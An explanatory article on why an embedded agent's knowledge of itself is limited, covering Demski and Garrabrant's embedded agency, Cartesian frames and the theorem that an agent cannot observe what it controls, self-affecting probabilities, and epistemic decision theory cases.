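# Limits on an agent's knowledge of itself: when self-observation changes what is observed

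## What it means for an agent to model itself from inside

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information, forms a model of the world and uses it to choose actions. People and chess programs are both agents. When an agent is part of the world it models, a full model of that world would have to include the agent itself. Unlike an outside observer, such an agent can change the facts it is trying to get right by forming the model, because forming it is an event in that world.

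*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with a surveyor who wants an accurate map of the final route of a road still under construction. The construction team will see the map and build the road so as to disprove it. If the map shows the road passing north of a hill, the builders take it south, and if the surveyor redraws it to the south, they go north.

Mapmaking normally relies on the territory staying the same whichever map is drawn. *Embedded Agency* explains why this fails when an agent models itself: "because the map is in the world, different maps create different worlds". The map changes the world by affecting what people do with it. If a surveyor gives builders a map of a road they have yet to finish, the northern map will lead to one road and the southern map to another, so she can't check both maps against the same road. She has to check each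 map against the road that would exist if she handed over that one. Demski and Garrabrant compare her problem to the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is not true", which is false if it is true and true if it is false.

An agent that models its own reasoning both predicts its decisions and makes them. The deliberation that produces the forecast "I will take the job" also settles whether the agent takes it. Self-observation changes what is observed through the ordinary effects of a belief on whoever holds it, or of a report on whoever reads it, so the change does not depend on quantum measurement.

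### Alexei and Emmy

Most theories of rational choice leave this problem out, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his mind every game he might be playing, and can only be unsure which one it is. He never has to think about himself, and can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging throughout the game.

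Emmy is an agent who lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. She has no controller for acting on it from outside, and her next action is another fact about that environment. Since she is smaller than the environment, she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it. She is also made of the same kind of parts as everything else, which is why she can think about herself.

Alexei is a dualistic agent, which means he stands outside his environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs, while Emmy is an embedded agent, part of the environment she models and acts on. The standard formal example of a dualistic agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learner, which weighs every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer program can carry out AIXI's calculation exactly, so AIXI cannot appear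 in any environment it considers, and questions about self-reference hardly arise for it.

The distinction is older than these characters. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), citing 2012 work by Orseau and Ring, described the separation of agent from environment as a "Cartesian dualist perspective". It objected that real agents depend on their surroundings for resources and can be spied on, manipulated and damaged. Orseau and Ring had offered a framework for embedded agents, but Demski and Garrabrant object that it still relies on a sort of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to place in it.

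*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines the self-model mathematically. Its embedded agent holds beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself, and its predictions split into two factors. The first, the self-model, is the probability of the agent's next action given the history so far. The second is the probability of what the agent will perceive next, given that history and action. A "decoupled" agent, which is roughly AIXI, revises its beliefs only on what it perceives. The embedded agent also revises them on its own actions, treating those actions as evidence about which universe it is in.

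The simplest embedded agent in that work has a self-model but ignores it when planning, while others use theirs. If an agent's forecast of its own action plays no part in its planning, the forecast cannot change the action through planning.

### Three difficulties that are easy to confuse

Someone who claims that no agent can fully know itself might mean that the self-model is too large, that forming it changes the agent, or that no self-report stays true once the agent has made it. These problems call for different remedies.

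A completely detailed model of the environment would have to contain a completely detailed model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, an agent "can't fit inside its own head". This limit applies only to models in full detail; a summary fits easily. A program can even obtain and use a complete copy of its own source code through a technique called quining. Demski and Garrabrant also allow that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the starting conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very approximately.

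Reactivity is a change in a state or an act caused by observing, predicting or reporting it. For example, a person who checks whether she is relaxed may tense up. The check doesn't require a large model of herself, since the question has a yes or no answer. Reactivity doesn't by itself make a report wrong. Someone who breaks a silence by saying "I am speaking" changes her own state, but her report is true.

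In some reactive cases, every available report makes itself false. The road example shows this without the problem of size, since the map fits on one sheet. The case is reactive because the builders read the map, and no map can be correct because they go against whatever it shows. If the possible reports cover every way things could turn out, a case with no stable report must be reactive. Otherwise, the report that matched the facts would go on matching them, since reports would make no difference to the facts. But a reactive case can still have a stable report, as when a person says "I am speaking" and makes it true by saying it.

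More memory might help an agent that is too small to hold a model of itself, but it would not help when a prediction changes the behavior it predicts. Keeping the prediction secret would help in that case. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone who resolves to do the opposite of whatever a predictor announces, so the predictor is either inaccurate or keeps its prediction to itself. An agent forecasting its own choice can do this less easily, since it would have to hide the forecast from the part of itself that decides, and then it could not use the forecast in deciding.

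### From report to fact

We can compare these cases using a report-to-fact function, f. For each report r that an agent could make, f(r) is the report that would be true if the agent made r. A fixed point of f is a report for which f(r) = r, meaning that the report is still correct after making it has had its effects.

Suppose the road can pass only north or south of the hill. Then there are two possible maps, and each could lead to either road, so there are exactly four functions from the report (the map) to the fact (the road).

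| What the builders do | Road if the map shows north | Road if the map shows south | Correct maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go north whatever the map shows | North | North | One: north |
| Go south whatever the map shows | South | South | One: south |
| Follow the map | North | South | Both |
| Defy the map | South | North | None |

If the builders ignore the map, the surveyor is in the same position as Alexei. The facts don't depend on her map, and she can be right or wrong about them in the ordinary way.

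If builders follow a mapmaker's map, it will be accurate whatever she draws. Accuracy therefore can't help her choose between two maps, and in choosing one she is really choosing which road gets built. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same situation from the predictor's side. If there are situations in which a person acts as predicted, a predictor can steer that person by choosing which self-consistent prediction to announce. A person's forecasts about herself can work this way too. If expecting to exercise tonight is enough to get her out of the house, and expecting to skip it is enough to keep her in, either forecast will come true, so she can't use the evidence to choose between them.

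If an agent with two options always does the opposite of what its self-model predicts, no prediction can be correct, so the function from prediction to action has no fixed point. Programmers know this function as negation, which swaps True and False. Milewski (2019), in *fixed points and diagonal arguments*, explains that negation's lack of a fixed point connects several results in logic and computing, including Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Turing's halting problem. These proofs construct a case that consults a predictor about itself and then does the opposite.

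Whether a report has a fixed point, a version that stays true after the builders read it, depends on what the report is about and which reports are allowed. A map of where the road stood yesterday has one even if the builders are spiteful and want to make the map wrong, because nothing they do now can move yesterday's road. Suppose instead that the surveyor reports a probability p that the road will go north. If the builders respond at random, going north with probability 1 − p, exactly one report is correct, p = 1/2. If they go north whenever p is below 1/2 and south otherwise, no report is correct, because any p below 1/2 makes the true probability 1 and any other p makes it 0.

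The problem in that last case is the jump at one half. If the true probability varies continuously with the reported one, some report between 0 and 1 must be correct, by the intermediate value theorem. Game theory uses a related solution. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who both want to win and can predict each other better than chance are in a situation like the liar paradox. Demski and Garrabrant explain that the standard solution is for each player to play every move with probability one third.

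### Limits of principle and limits of practice

A limit of principle would remain even with more time, memory or skill. A limit of practice comes from finite resources or poor instruments, and improving them could reduce it. The surveyor with defiant builders faces a limit of principle, because both of her possible maps are wrong and better equipment will not produce a third. If the builders ignore her and her measurements are imprecise, the limit is one of practice. It is also one of practice if a correct map exists among millions of candidates and she lacks the time to find it, although the search might be so long that the difference hardly matters to her.

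Showing that an agent's self-knowledge is limited in principle, and not just in practice, takes a proof that, under stated assumptions, every possible report fails whatever resources the agent has. Such a proof can be indisputable and still apply to very few cases, so the debate tends to shift to whether the agent sees its own forecast before acting, whether it must give a definite answer, and whether it does the opposite of what it forecast. If the forecast is hidden from the agent, for example, the proof still holds but doesn't cover that case.

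If an agent's errors in describing itself shrink as it gets more memory, more time or better training, then those errors came from a lack of these resources. This is evidence that the limit is practical. A working self-model that answers the disputed question correctly is stronger evidence. Failed experiments alone cannot establish a limit in principle, because there may always be a method nobody has tried.

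Demski and Garrabrant write that paradoxes of self-reference make an accurate world-model "not just wildly impractical, but in a certain sense impossible". The qualification "in a certain sense" is needed because they go on to describe reflective oracles, idealized devices that answer questions about machines which may consult the same device. These oracles avoid contradiction by randomizing wherever a definite answer would produce one. The impossibility therefore applies to definite answers and can disappear for random ones. However, agents built on reflective oracles need unlimited processing power, which no embedded agent has.

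### The works behind the thesis

The general thesis is that an agent's knowledge of itself is limited because the agent alters what it observes, somewhat as a measure becomes less reliable when it is used as a target. This thesis is a reconstruction from several works by Scott Garrabrant and his co-authors, each of which supplies only part of it. *Embedded Agency*, which Demski and Garrabrant first released in 2018 and substantially updated in August 2020, contributes the ideas that an agent's map of the world is itself part of that world and that the agent is smaller than the world it maps. It is an informal survey of open problems and does not try to prove a general limit on self-knowledge.

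The comparison with targets and measures comes from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which sorts the ways a measure stops tracking a goal once somebody optimizes the measure. According to Garrabrant's note on the paper, MIRI's *New paper* (2018), he proposed the taxonomy and Manheim helped write it up in more detail. The paper is about metrics and optimization, so calling self-observation "Goodhart-like" is an analogy. The road example gives some reason for caution about it, since the surveyor's map fails even though she is not trying to raise any score.

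*Logical Induction* (2016) rules out any version of the thesis on which self-observation always spoils what it observes. It concerns logical inductors, computable processes that assign probabilities to logical sentences and that no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit. One of its theorems covers a logical inductor's beliefs about its own current probabilities. The theorem applies to suitable sequences of sentences, each paired with an interval of probabilities. If the inductor's probability for a sentence lies inside the interval by a small margin, the inductor becomes nearly certain that it lies inside. If the probability lies outside by the same margin, the inductor becomes nearly certain that it lies outside. Both the margin and the remaining doubt shrink towards zero over time, though the theorem guarantees nothing for probabilities within the margin of an endpoint. *A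 Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) concludes that logical inductors can have accurate beliefs about their own current beliefs "without paradox".

The remaining source, *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), presents part of a mathematical framework for describing choices, which Garrabrant had developed in full the year before. A Cartesian frame is a table whose rows are the agent's options, whose columns are the possible states of the environment, and whose entries are the worlds that result. Within any one frame, the agent is formally separate from its environment and free to choose a row, just as Alexei is. But each frame is only one way of dividing the world into agent and environment, and a different division gives a different frame. Even Emmy can therefore have a dualistic description, as long as the boundary between her and her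 environment is treated as part of the description and not as a feature of the world itself.

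## A theorem that an agent cannot observe what it controls

In a Cartesian frame, which separates an agent from its environment, the agent cannot both bring about and respond to the same fact, except in one degenerate case. The proof takes only a few lines, and it also applies to facts about the agent's own behavior.

Formally, a Cartesian frame's table is a function that takes an option a (a row) and a state of the environment e (a column) and returns a world, written a·e. The table contains no probabilities or preferences, and it does not indicate which row the agent will choose. An option can be a single act or a whole policy, such as "carry an umbrella only if it rains".

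A fact corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true, so "it is raining" corresponds to the set of all rainy worlds. A world lies inside the fact if it belongs to that set, and outside it otherwise.

### Control and observation in the umbrella tables

In a 2020 talk on Cartesian frames, Garrabrant used the example of an agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a day that may be rainy or sunny. Suppose the agent has to decide before learning the weather.

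| Option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
| Don't carry | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |

She can ensure a fact if at least one of her rows lies entirely inside it, and she can prevent a fact if at least one row lies entirely outside it. If she can do both, the fact is controllable. She can ensure "I have an umbrella" by carrying the umbrella and prevent it by leaving the umbrella at home, so that fact is controllable. She can also ensure "I have an umbrella or it is raining", but she can't prevent it, because it might rain whatever she does. She can neither ensure nor prevent rain.

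Ensuring is close to what the philosopher Richard Jeffrey meant by an act, which he defined, in a phrase Garrabrant and colleagues quote, as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". An agent can ensure more than her own bodily movements. If she can ensure that she has an umbrella, she can also ensure everything that follows from her having one.

The framework also defines observation through choice. A fact S is observable if, for any two options a0 and a1, the agent also has an option that amounts to "if S, do a0; if not, do a1". More exactly, this conditional option must produce the same world as a0 whenever the world it produces is in S, and the same world as a1 whenever the world it produces is outside S. Whether S holds therefore depends on the world that the conditional option itself produces. This matters a great deal when S is about what the agent does,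 but not when S is about the weather.

In the table above, she cannot observe the rain. If a0 is carrying the umbrella and a1 is leaving it at home, the conditional option would give her an umbrella in the rain and none in the sun, but neither row does that. If she looks out of the window before deciding, she has four options.

| Option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
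| Never carry | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry only if it rains | Umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry only if it is sunny | No umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |

Now she can observe the rain, because for any two rows, some row copies the first in the rain column and the second in the sun column. She still controls whether she has an umbrella. Being able to see the rain also lets her control whether her carrying one matches the weather, but not whether it rains.

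### Why control excludes observation

The theorem depends on the lemma that if S is observable, every column of the table lies either wholly inside S or wholly outside it. In other words, once the environment's state is fixed, nothing the agent does affects whether the outcome is in S.

To prove the lemma, suppose that some column e contains both a world inside S and a world outside it. Let a0 be an option whose world in that column is outside S, and let a1 be an option whose world there is inside S. If S were observable, the agent would have an option a that copies a0 where S is true and copies a1 where S is false. Now consider the world a·e:

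- If a·e is inside S, then a must copy a0 there. So a·e is the same world as a0·e, which is outside S.
- If a·e is outside S, then a must copy a1 there. So a·e is the same world as a1·e, which is inside S.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the agent has no such option, and S is not observable. The proof relies on choosing a0 and a1 so that the agent would make S false if it is true and true if it is false. This is a diagonal argument, like the proofs about programs that do the opposite of what a predictor forecasts.

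The converse of the lemma is false. In the two-row umbrella table, each column determines whether it is raining, but the agent can't observe the rain because none of her options makes her action depend on it.

If S is controllable, one row lies entirely inside S and another lies entirely outside it. Every column crosses both rows, so every column contains a world inside S and a world outside it. By the lemma, S is not observable. The theorem requires the environment to have at least one possible state. If the table had no columns, every statement about "all the columns" would be trivially true, and an agent with options would both control and observe everything.

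A related result applies to facts that the agent can ensure but might not be able to prevent. If the agent can ensure S, some row contains only worlds in S, so every column contains at least one such world. If S is also observable, no column can contain worlds both inside and outside S, so every world in the table is in S. This means that any fact the agent can both observe and ensure is inevitable. By the same reasoning, any fact it can both observe and prevent is impossible. If the woman with the umbrella could both observe and ensure that she was carrying it, she would be unable to leave it at home.

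*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) proves the theorem again by splitting the agent's frame in two. If an agent can observe S, its frame is equivalent, ignoring duplicate rows and columns, to a combination of two smaller frames, one containing only worlds where S is true and the other only worlds where S is false. The environment determines which smaller frame the agent is in, and the agent picks a move for each. The umbrella table splits this way for rain. She has two moves in the rainy frame and two in the sunny frame, and the four combinations are her four rows.

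Suppose an agent can both observe S and ensure it. The option that ensures S must make S true even in the game where every world makes it false. This is possible only if that game has no possible states of the environment, which means it never arises. If the agent can also prevent S, the other game never arises either, so the environment has no possible states at all. The proof shows that observation in this framework requires the environment to separate the cases where S is true from those where it is false, regardless of the agent's choice.

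### Applying the theorem to an agent's own policy

We can use the umbrella tables to apply the theorem to a fact about the agent's own policy, though they were not designed as an example of self-knowledge. Suppose the woman has all four options and can see the weather. Let S be the fact "my carrying matches the rain", which is true if she carries an umbrella in the rain or no umbrella in the sun.

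| Option | Is S true in rain? | Is S true in sun? |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | Yes | No |
| Never carry | No | Yes |
| Carry only if it rains | Yes | Yes |
| Carry only if it is sunny | No | No |

She can ensure S by carrying only if it rains, and prevent it by carrying only if it is sunny. S is therefore controllable, so by the theorem she cannot observe it, even though she can see the weather perfectly well.

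The policy that causes the problem is "if I am tracking the rain, stop; if not, start". In the definition of observability, a0 is carrying an umbrella only if it is sunny, and a1 is carrying one only if it rains. Suppose it is raining and she tries to follow this policy. If she has her umbrella, she is tracking the rain, so the policy requires her to act as in a0 and have no umbrella. If she has no umbrella, she isn't tracking the rain, so the policy requires her to act as in a1 and have one. Either way, she breaks the policy. The same happens on a sunny day, with the two cases reversed.

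She is in the position of the builders who defy the surveyor's map, except that she is also the surveyor. But she can follow some policies that mention S, such as "if I am tracking the rain, keep tracking it; if not, keep doing the opposite". She can do this by carrying only if it rains, which makes S always true, or by carrying only if it is sunny, which makes S always false. This is like the case where the builders follow the map and both maps are correct.

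With four options there are sixteen ways to choose a0 and a1. She cannot carry out a policy that depends on S if there is some weather in which a0 would make S false and a1 would make it true. This rules out seven of the sixteen policies and leaves nine that she can carry out. If the policies depend on the rain instead of on S, she can carry out all sixteen. The definition of "observable" requires that she be able to carry out every policy, so S counts as unobservable.

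Observation can fail even when she has only partial control over S. Garrabrant also considers a table with a third column, in which a meteor strikes and the agent is never born. Every row has the same world in that column, so there is no longer any fact that she can both ensure and prevent. In particular, she can't ensure that her carrying matches the rain, because the meteor might strike. But she still can't observe S, because her choice still affects it in the rain and in the sun. By the lemma, a fact is unobservable if the agent's choice affects it in even one possible state of the environment.

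### Observing an earlier self

The limit disappears once the choice is in the past. Suppose that in the evening the woman either writes "I tracked the rain today" in her diary or leaves the page blank. An option for the whole day now combines an umbrella policy with a diary policy. She remembers the weather, so she has four diary policies: always write, never write, write only if it rained, and write only if it was sunny. This gives her sixteen options for the day. As an agent who chooses for the whole day, she still cannot observe S, because her choice of umbrella policy affects it.

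We can describe her in the evening with an operation that Garrabrant and colleagues call externalizing, which moves some of an agent's choices into the environment. We first group her options by umbrella policy, with four options in each group. In the new frame, the environment selects both the group and the weather, and the agent specifies which member of each group she would choose. The umbrella policy is then already in place for the evening agent, as the weather is.

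The environment of the new frame has eight states, one for each combination of the four umbrella policies and two kinds of weather. These states are the eight cells of the table above, now used as columns, and each determines whether S is true. The evening agent has 256 options because she picks one of four diary policies for each of the four umbrella policies she might have followed. Those options cover every pattern of writing or not writing across the eight columns, including writing the sentence exactly when it is true, so S is observable.

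In exchange, she has lost control over S, because nothing she writes will change whether she tracked the rain. More generally, when an agent moves through time and we externalize each choice after the agent has made it, the set of observable facts never shrinks and the set of controllable facts never grows.

Externalizing produces what Garrabrant calls a multiplicative subagent. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* compares such a subagent to a football player on a team. On this view, the woman in the morning and the woman in the evening are teammates who together make up the agent who acts over the whole day. Each treats the other's contribution as part of her environment.

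Committing is a different operation, which deletes some of the agent's options and leaves the environment unchanged. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver who can take the seaside road, the highway or a country road, and who commits to not taking the country road. An agent that has made a commitment is an additive subagent of the same agent before the commitment.

Suppose the woman commits in the morning to carrying her umbrella exactly when it rains, and leaves the diary for later. Every option she has left makes S true, so S is now observable, but only because it has become inevitable. If she instead commits to always carrying the umbrella, S is true on rainy days and false on sunny ones, so she can observe S by looking at the weather. A partial commitment that leaves two umbrella policies open isn't enough to make S observable, because any two of them give S different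 truth values in at least one kind of weather.

Both operations let her observe S by taking the umbrella decision away from her. After she commits, the table contains only the policy she committed to, so she can take her decision as given. After externalizing, the table still contains all four policies, and she can respond to whichever one she followed. Externalizing suits someone who looks back to find out what she did.

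It also assumes that she looks back without error, because her evening options can depend on the earlier choice in any way. A real person might forget whether she took the umbrella. She would then lack some of the 256 options, and S could be unobservable for her again. She could remove this practical limit by keeping better records, though they wouldn't help her in the morning.

### Is the result true by definition?

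An obvious objection is that the framework defines "observable" so strictly that the theorem is built into the definition. To observe S in this sense, an agent must be able to carry out every policy that depends on S, including ones nobody would want to follow. Observing something in the ordinary sense doesn't require this.

The definition gives results that would be absurd if "observing" meant seeing or knowing. An agent with only one option counts as observing every fact, because "if S, do a; if not, do a" is the same as doing a. A bystander who can do nothing therefore observes everything, even if she perceives nothing. An agent that can choose any world, without interference from the environment, can observe only trivial facts, which are true everywhere or nowhere. In the meteor example, the agent counts as observing whether the meteor strikes, although she doesn't exist if it does.

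Garrabrant replies that the conditional policy in the proof can't be carried out even in principle. This makes the case different from other failures of observation. When the woman can't see the weather, she can't observe the rain because her table lacks two rows, and she gains them by looking out of the window. But no additional row would let her observe whether she is tracking the rain.

The smallest example has one column and two rows, with the world w0 in one row and the world w1 in the other. Let S be the fact that the world is w1. Suppose we try to add a row for the policy "if S is true, choose the row that gives w0; otherwise, choose the row that gives w1". This row has a single cell. If we put w1 there, S is true and the policy requires w0. If we put any other world there, S is false and the policy requires w1. So no world can fill the cell, however large or clever the agent is.

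So the result doesn't depend on which options the agent has. A more tolerant definition doesn't avoid it either. Suppose the agent only has to distinguish clear cases of S from clear cases of its opposite, and may copy either a0 or a1 in all other cases. If a column contains a clear case of each, we can let a0 produce the clear case of the opposite and a1 the clear case of S. The conditional option must then produce one of these two worlds, but producing either one requires it to have produced the other, which is still a contradiction.

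But the reply shows only that nobody could meet the standard for a fact that depends on their own choice, not that self-knowledge has to meet it. People often know what they are doing without being able to do the opposite of whatever they know they are doing.

The diary example shows how much self-knowledge the theorem allows. The agent who chooses for the whole day cannot observe S, but four of her sixteen options produce a diary that is correct about S in any weather, one for each umbrella policy. If she always carries the umbrella, for example, she should write the sentence only if it rained. If she carries it only when it rains, she should always write the sentence. She can therefore choose both her actions and an accurate record of them in a single decision, but she cannot also make the umbrella policy depend on that record in any way she likes. The theorem limits how an agent can use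 facts about itself when making the choices that settle those facts, but it does not rule out knowing them.

### Coarse descriptions and approximate observation

Whether a fact is observable also depends on how much detail the worlds contain. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* explains that a conditional policy only has to be indistinguishable from the policies it copies, and that whether two policies are distinguishable depends on the level of description. In the umbrella table, always carrying the umbrella and carrying it only if it rains lead to the same world on a rainy day, because the worlds record only the weather and the umbrella, not the difference inside the agent.

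Suppose we add that difference, so that each world also records which policy the woman is following. Then no row can copy another, because every world in a row records that row's policy. She can no longer observe the rain, even though she looks out of the same window and makes the same choices. By this definition, a world-model that describes the agent's own policy in more detail can leave the agent with fewer observable facts about everything else. This seems more like a feature of the definition than a discovery about agents, and going back to the coarser description removes it.

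However, a coarser description, which treats several worlds as one, can't make S observable. As long as each merged world still determines whether her carrying matches the rain, any column that contained both answers will still contain both. Only a description that leaves out the match removes the conflict, and she can't ask about the match in that description.

The theorem also doesn't cover observation that is only approximately reliable. Suppose the woman had a device that was right nine times out of ten about whether she was tracking the rain. A Cartesian frame cannot represent this because it has no probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues list adding a probability measure over environments as future work. Without one, the theorem sets no upper limit on the device's accuracy and doesn't show how that accuracy would change as she gained more influence over the answer.

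For the same reason, the lemma doesn't distinguish between large and small amounts of influence. Someone's habits might be so strong that her decision about the umbrella affects S on only one day in a thousand. Her choice still makes a difference in one column, so S is strictly unobservable, just as it would be if her choice made a difference every day. For most purposes, though, she could treat S as a fixed fact about herself and rarely be wrong.

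Finally, a Cartesian frame doesn't represent an agent's beliefs, including any expectation about which row it will choose. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to cases where someone's expectation about what she will do makes her more or less likely to do it.

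## Beliefs that change whether they are true

Cartesian frames leave beliefs out, but Garrabrant discusses them in an informal argument about when an agent should use probabilities. He pictures the world as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for something that could turn out in different ways. An arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first. The agent is one of the nodes, so other facts can depend on what it believes as well as on what it does.

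### Facts in an agent's past, in its future, and in neither

A fact is in the agent's past if a path of arrows runs from the fact to the agent, and in the agent's future if a path runs from the agent to the fact. Garrabrant calls every other fact "space-like separated" from the agent. The term comes from relativity, where it describes two events too far apart for light to travel from one to the other in the time between them.

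Garrabrant's definition doesn't depend on calendar dates. A letter that burned a century ago and never affected anything the agent has seen or thought is space-like separated from the agent. So is the date on which the Sun will engulf the Earth. The definition therefore doesn't place that date in our future, although one critic offered it as a counterexample because it lies ahead of us and our beliefs don't affect it.

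Facts in the agent's past are the ones it observes, and facts in its future are the ones it controls. The arrows in a Bayesian network never form a loop, so no fact can be in both groups, much as an agent in a Cartesian frame can't both observe and control a fact. Control is a looser notion in the network, though, because a fact is in the agent's future if it depends on the agent at all, even if the agent can neither ensure nor prevent it and would rather not affect it.

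Garrabrant holds that an agent knows its past, so it needs no probabilities there, and that it should use Bayesian probability for facts that are space-like separated from it. He argues that the usual reasons for using Bayesian probability don't apply to facts in the agent's future, because those reasons assume that believing something doesn't affect whether it is true.

One of those reasons concerns accuracy. Suppose a woman gives probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain, which breaks the rule that the two must add up to 1. We can score her by squared error, the square of the difference between each probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. If it rains, her errors are 0.16 and 0.36, which add up to 0.52. If it stays dry, the total is the same. Had she given 0.5 to each, her total error would have been only 0.5, whether or not it rained.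 Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* credits the general result to the philosopher James Joyce, who proved in 1998 that, for a range of ways of scoring accuracy, any probabilities that break the rules have an alternative that scores better in every possible world.

This comparison changes her probabilities but holds the weather fixed, which is reasonable because her beliefs don't affect the weather. If the rain did depend on what she believed, moving from 0.6 to 0.5 might change whether it rained. A better score in each fixed world would then not guarantee a better score in the world she ended up in.

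Garrabrant also suspects that it may be a "type error" to speak of knowing what one controls. Programmers use the term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing, such as taking the square root of a word. If a man wonders whether he will go to the beach this evening, he can settle the question by deciding, and until he decides there may be nothing for him to find out. Garrabrant raises this only as a doubt and gives no argument for it. He also allows that most facts about an agent's future depend partly on things it doesn't control. Whether the man gets wet at the beach depends on his decision to go and on the rain, and he should use ordinary probabilities for the rain.

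Readers objected to the claim that we know our past, because if we did, we would not need detectives or historians. One gave the example of a coin that someone flips in front of him and covers as it lands. Garrabrant's definition can handle this case by treating the flip and its result separately. The flip is in the observer's past because it affects what he sees, but the side that came up has not affected him yet, so it is space-like separated from him.

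The split doesn't always work. Suppose someone picks a coin's bias at random, flips the coin many times and shows the observer some of the results. The bias affects what the observer sees, so it is in his past, yet he can only estimate it. Garrabrant raised this example himself and conceded the point. An agent therefore needs probabilities for some past facts as well. Garrabrant's main claim still holds, because the coin's bias stays the same whatever the observer believes.

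### One sentence with no accurate probability, and one with two

An agent can control a fact without wanting to. Garrabrant's example is the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence". If the agent assigns it a probability p below 1/2, the sentence is true, and the squared error is (1 − p)². If p is 1/2 or more, the sentence is false, and the squared error is p².

Changing "less than" to "at least" gives a sentence that fulfills itself. It is true if p is 1/2 or more, and false otherwise.

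| Probability assigned | Error for "less than 1/2" | Error for "at least 1/2" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (true) | 0 (false) |
| 0.25 | 0.5625 (true) | 0.0625 (false) |
| 0.49 | 0.2601 (true) | 0.2401 (false) |
| 0.5 | 0.25 (false) | 0.25 (true) |
| 0.75 | 0.5625 (false) | 0.0625 (true) |
| 1 | 1 (false) | 0 (true) |

For the first sentence, the smallest possible error is 0.25, at p = 1/2. Only 0 or 1 could match the truth exactly, but assigning 0 makes the sentence true and assigning 1 makes it false. The agent is in the same position as the surveyor whose builders go north whenever she reports a probability below one half. An agent that notices it has assigned 1/2 can work out that the sentence is false, which is a reason to lower the probability, but lowering it makes the sentence true.

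The unavoidable error depends on the threshold. If an agent assigns probability 0.89 to the sentence "You assign probability less than 0.9 to this sentence", the sentence is true and the squared error is only 0.0121. Moving closer to 0.9 reduces the error slightly, but at 0.9 the sentence becomes false and the error jumps to 0.81. There is no best probability, although the agent can get its error as close to 0.01 as it likes.

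The "at least 1/2" sentence has two accurate probabilities, 0 and 1. No evidence favors either one beforehand, as with the builders who follow the map.

The structure of these artificial-looking sentences also appears wherever people act on a forecast or see someone else's. One reader of Garrabrant's argument recalled a prediction-market game at rationality workshops, where the organizers told players that the best strategy was always to write down their true probability. Players could break the game by opening a market on whether that market's last bet would be under 50%. In Carr's example, from a television comedy, an out-of-work actor auditions for the part of a frightened prison inmate. If he believes he won't get the part, he will be visibly afraid and so more likely to get it.

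### Do the rules of probability still apply?

The most forceful critic of Garrabrant's argument had worked through Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability by extending ordinary logic to degrees of plausibility. He pointed out that none of the theorems behind Bayesian probability refer to time. This only partly answers Garrabrant, whose argument is about what depends on what, not about time in the ordinary sense. But Cox's derivation doesn't rely on accuracy either, so a gap in the accuracy argument doesn't undermine it. Someone who accepts the rules on Cox's grounds has no obvious reason to drop them for beliefs that affect their own truth.

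However, an agent that obeys the rules and understands the "less than 1/2" sentence cannot be both certain and correct about the probability p that it assigns to the sentence. If it were, and p were below 1/2, it would be certain that the sentence is true, so the rules would require p to be 1. If p were 1/2 or more, it would be certain that the sentence is false, so the rules would require p to be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so the agent must be uncertain or mistaken about p. If it assigns 1/2 to the sentence, for example, it must also assign 1/2 to the claim that its probability for the sentence is below 1/2.

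This limit on self-knowledge is one of principle, but it is narrow. It applies to exact certainty about one's own probability for a sentence whose truth depends on that probability. A little uncertainty is enough to avoid it, which is roughly how logical inductors handle such sentences.

The same critic suggested that Bayesian probability can handle these situations if the model includes the agent. That is right for an onlooker, such as a friend who knows how the actor's confidence affects his audition. The friend can estimate the actor's confidence and then calculate his chances by the usual rules. The actor can use the same model to learn how his chances depend on his belief, but he can't use it to choose among several beliefs that would each be correct once he held them, or to find a correct belief if none would be correct once he held it.

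### Choosing beliefs for the accuracy they bring about

If holding a belief can make it more accurate, perhaps a rational person should hold whichever beliefs would be most accurate if she held them. Philosophers have argued about this mainly through imaginary cases. They call a degree of belief between 0 and 1 a "credence". They don't assume that anyone can choose credences at will, but they evaluate credences as if someone had chosen them.

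Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, discuss three cases that the philosopher Hilary Greaves published in 2013. In one, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of clearing it equals his credence that he will. In another, Alice has an insecure boss who prefers to promote people who lack confidence. If her credence that he will promote her is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. Konek and Levinstein add a harsher version of Alice's case, similar to one by the philosopher Michael Caie, in which the boss is sure to promote her if her credence is below 1/2 and sure not to otherwise.

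| Case | Chance if the credence is x | Expected squared error | Most accurate to adopt | Credences that match the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's leap | x | x(1 − x) | 0 or 1 | All |
| Alice's promotion | 1 − x | x³ + (1 − x)³ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Harsher promotion | 1 if x is below 1/2, otherwise 0 | (1 − x)² if x is below 1/2, otherwise x² | 1/2 | None |

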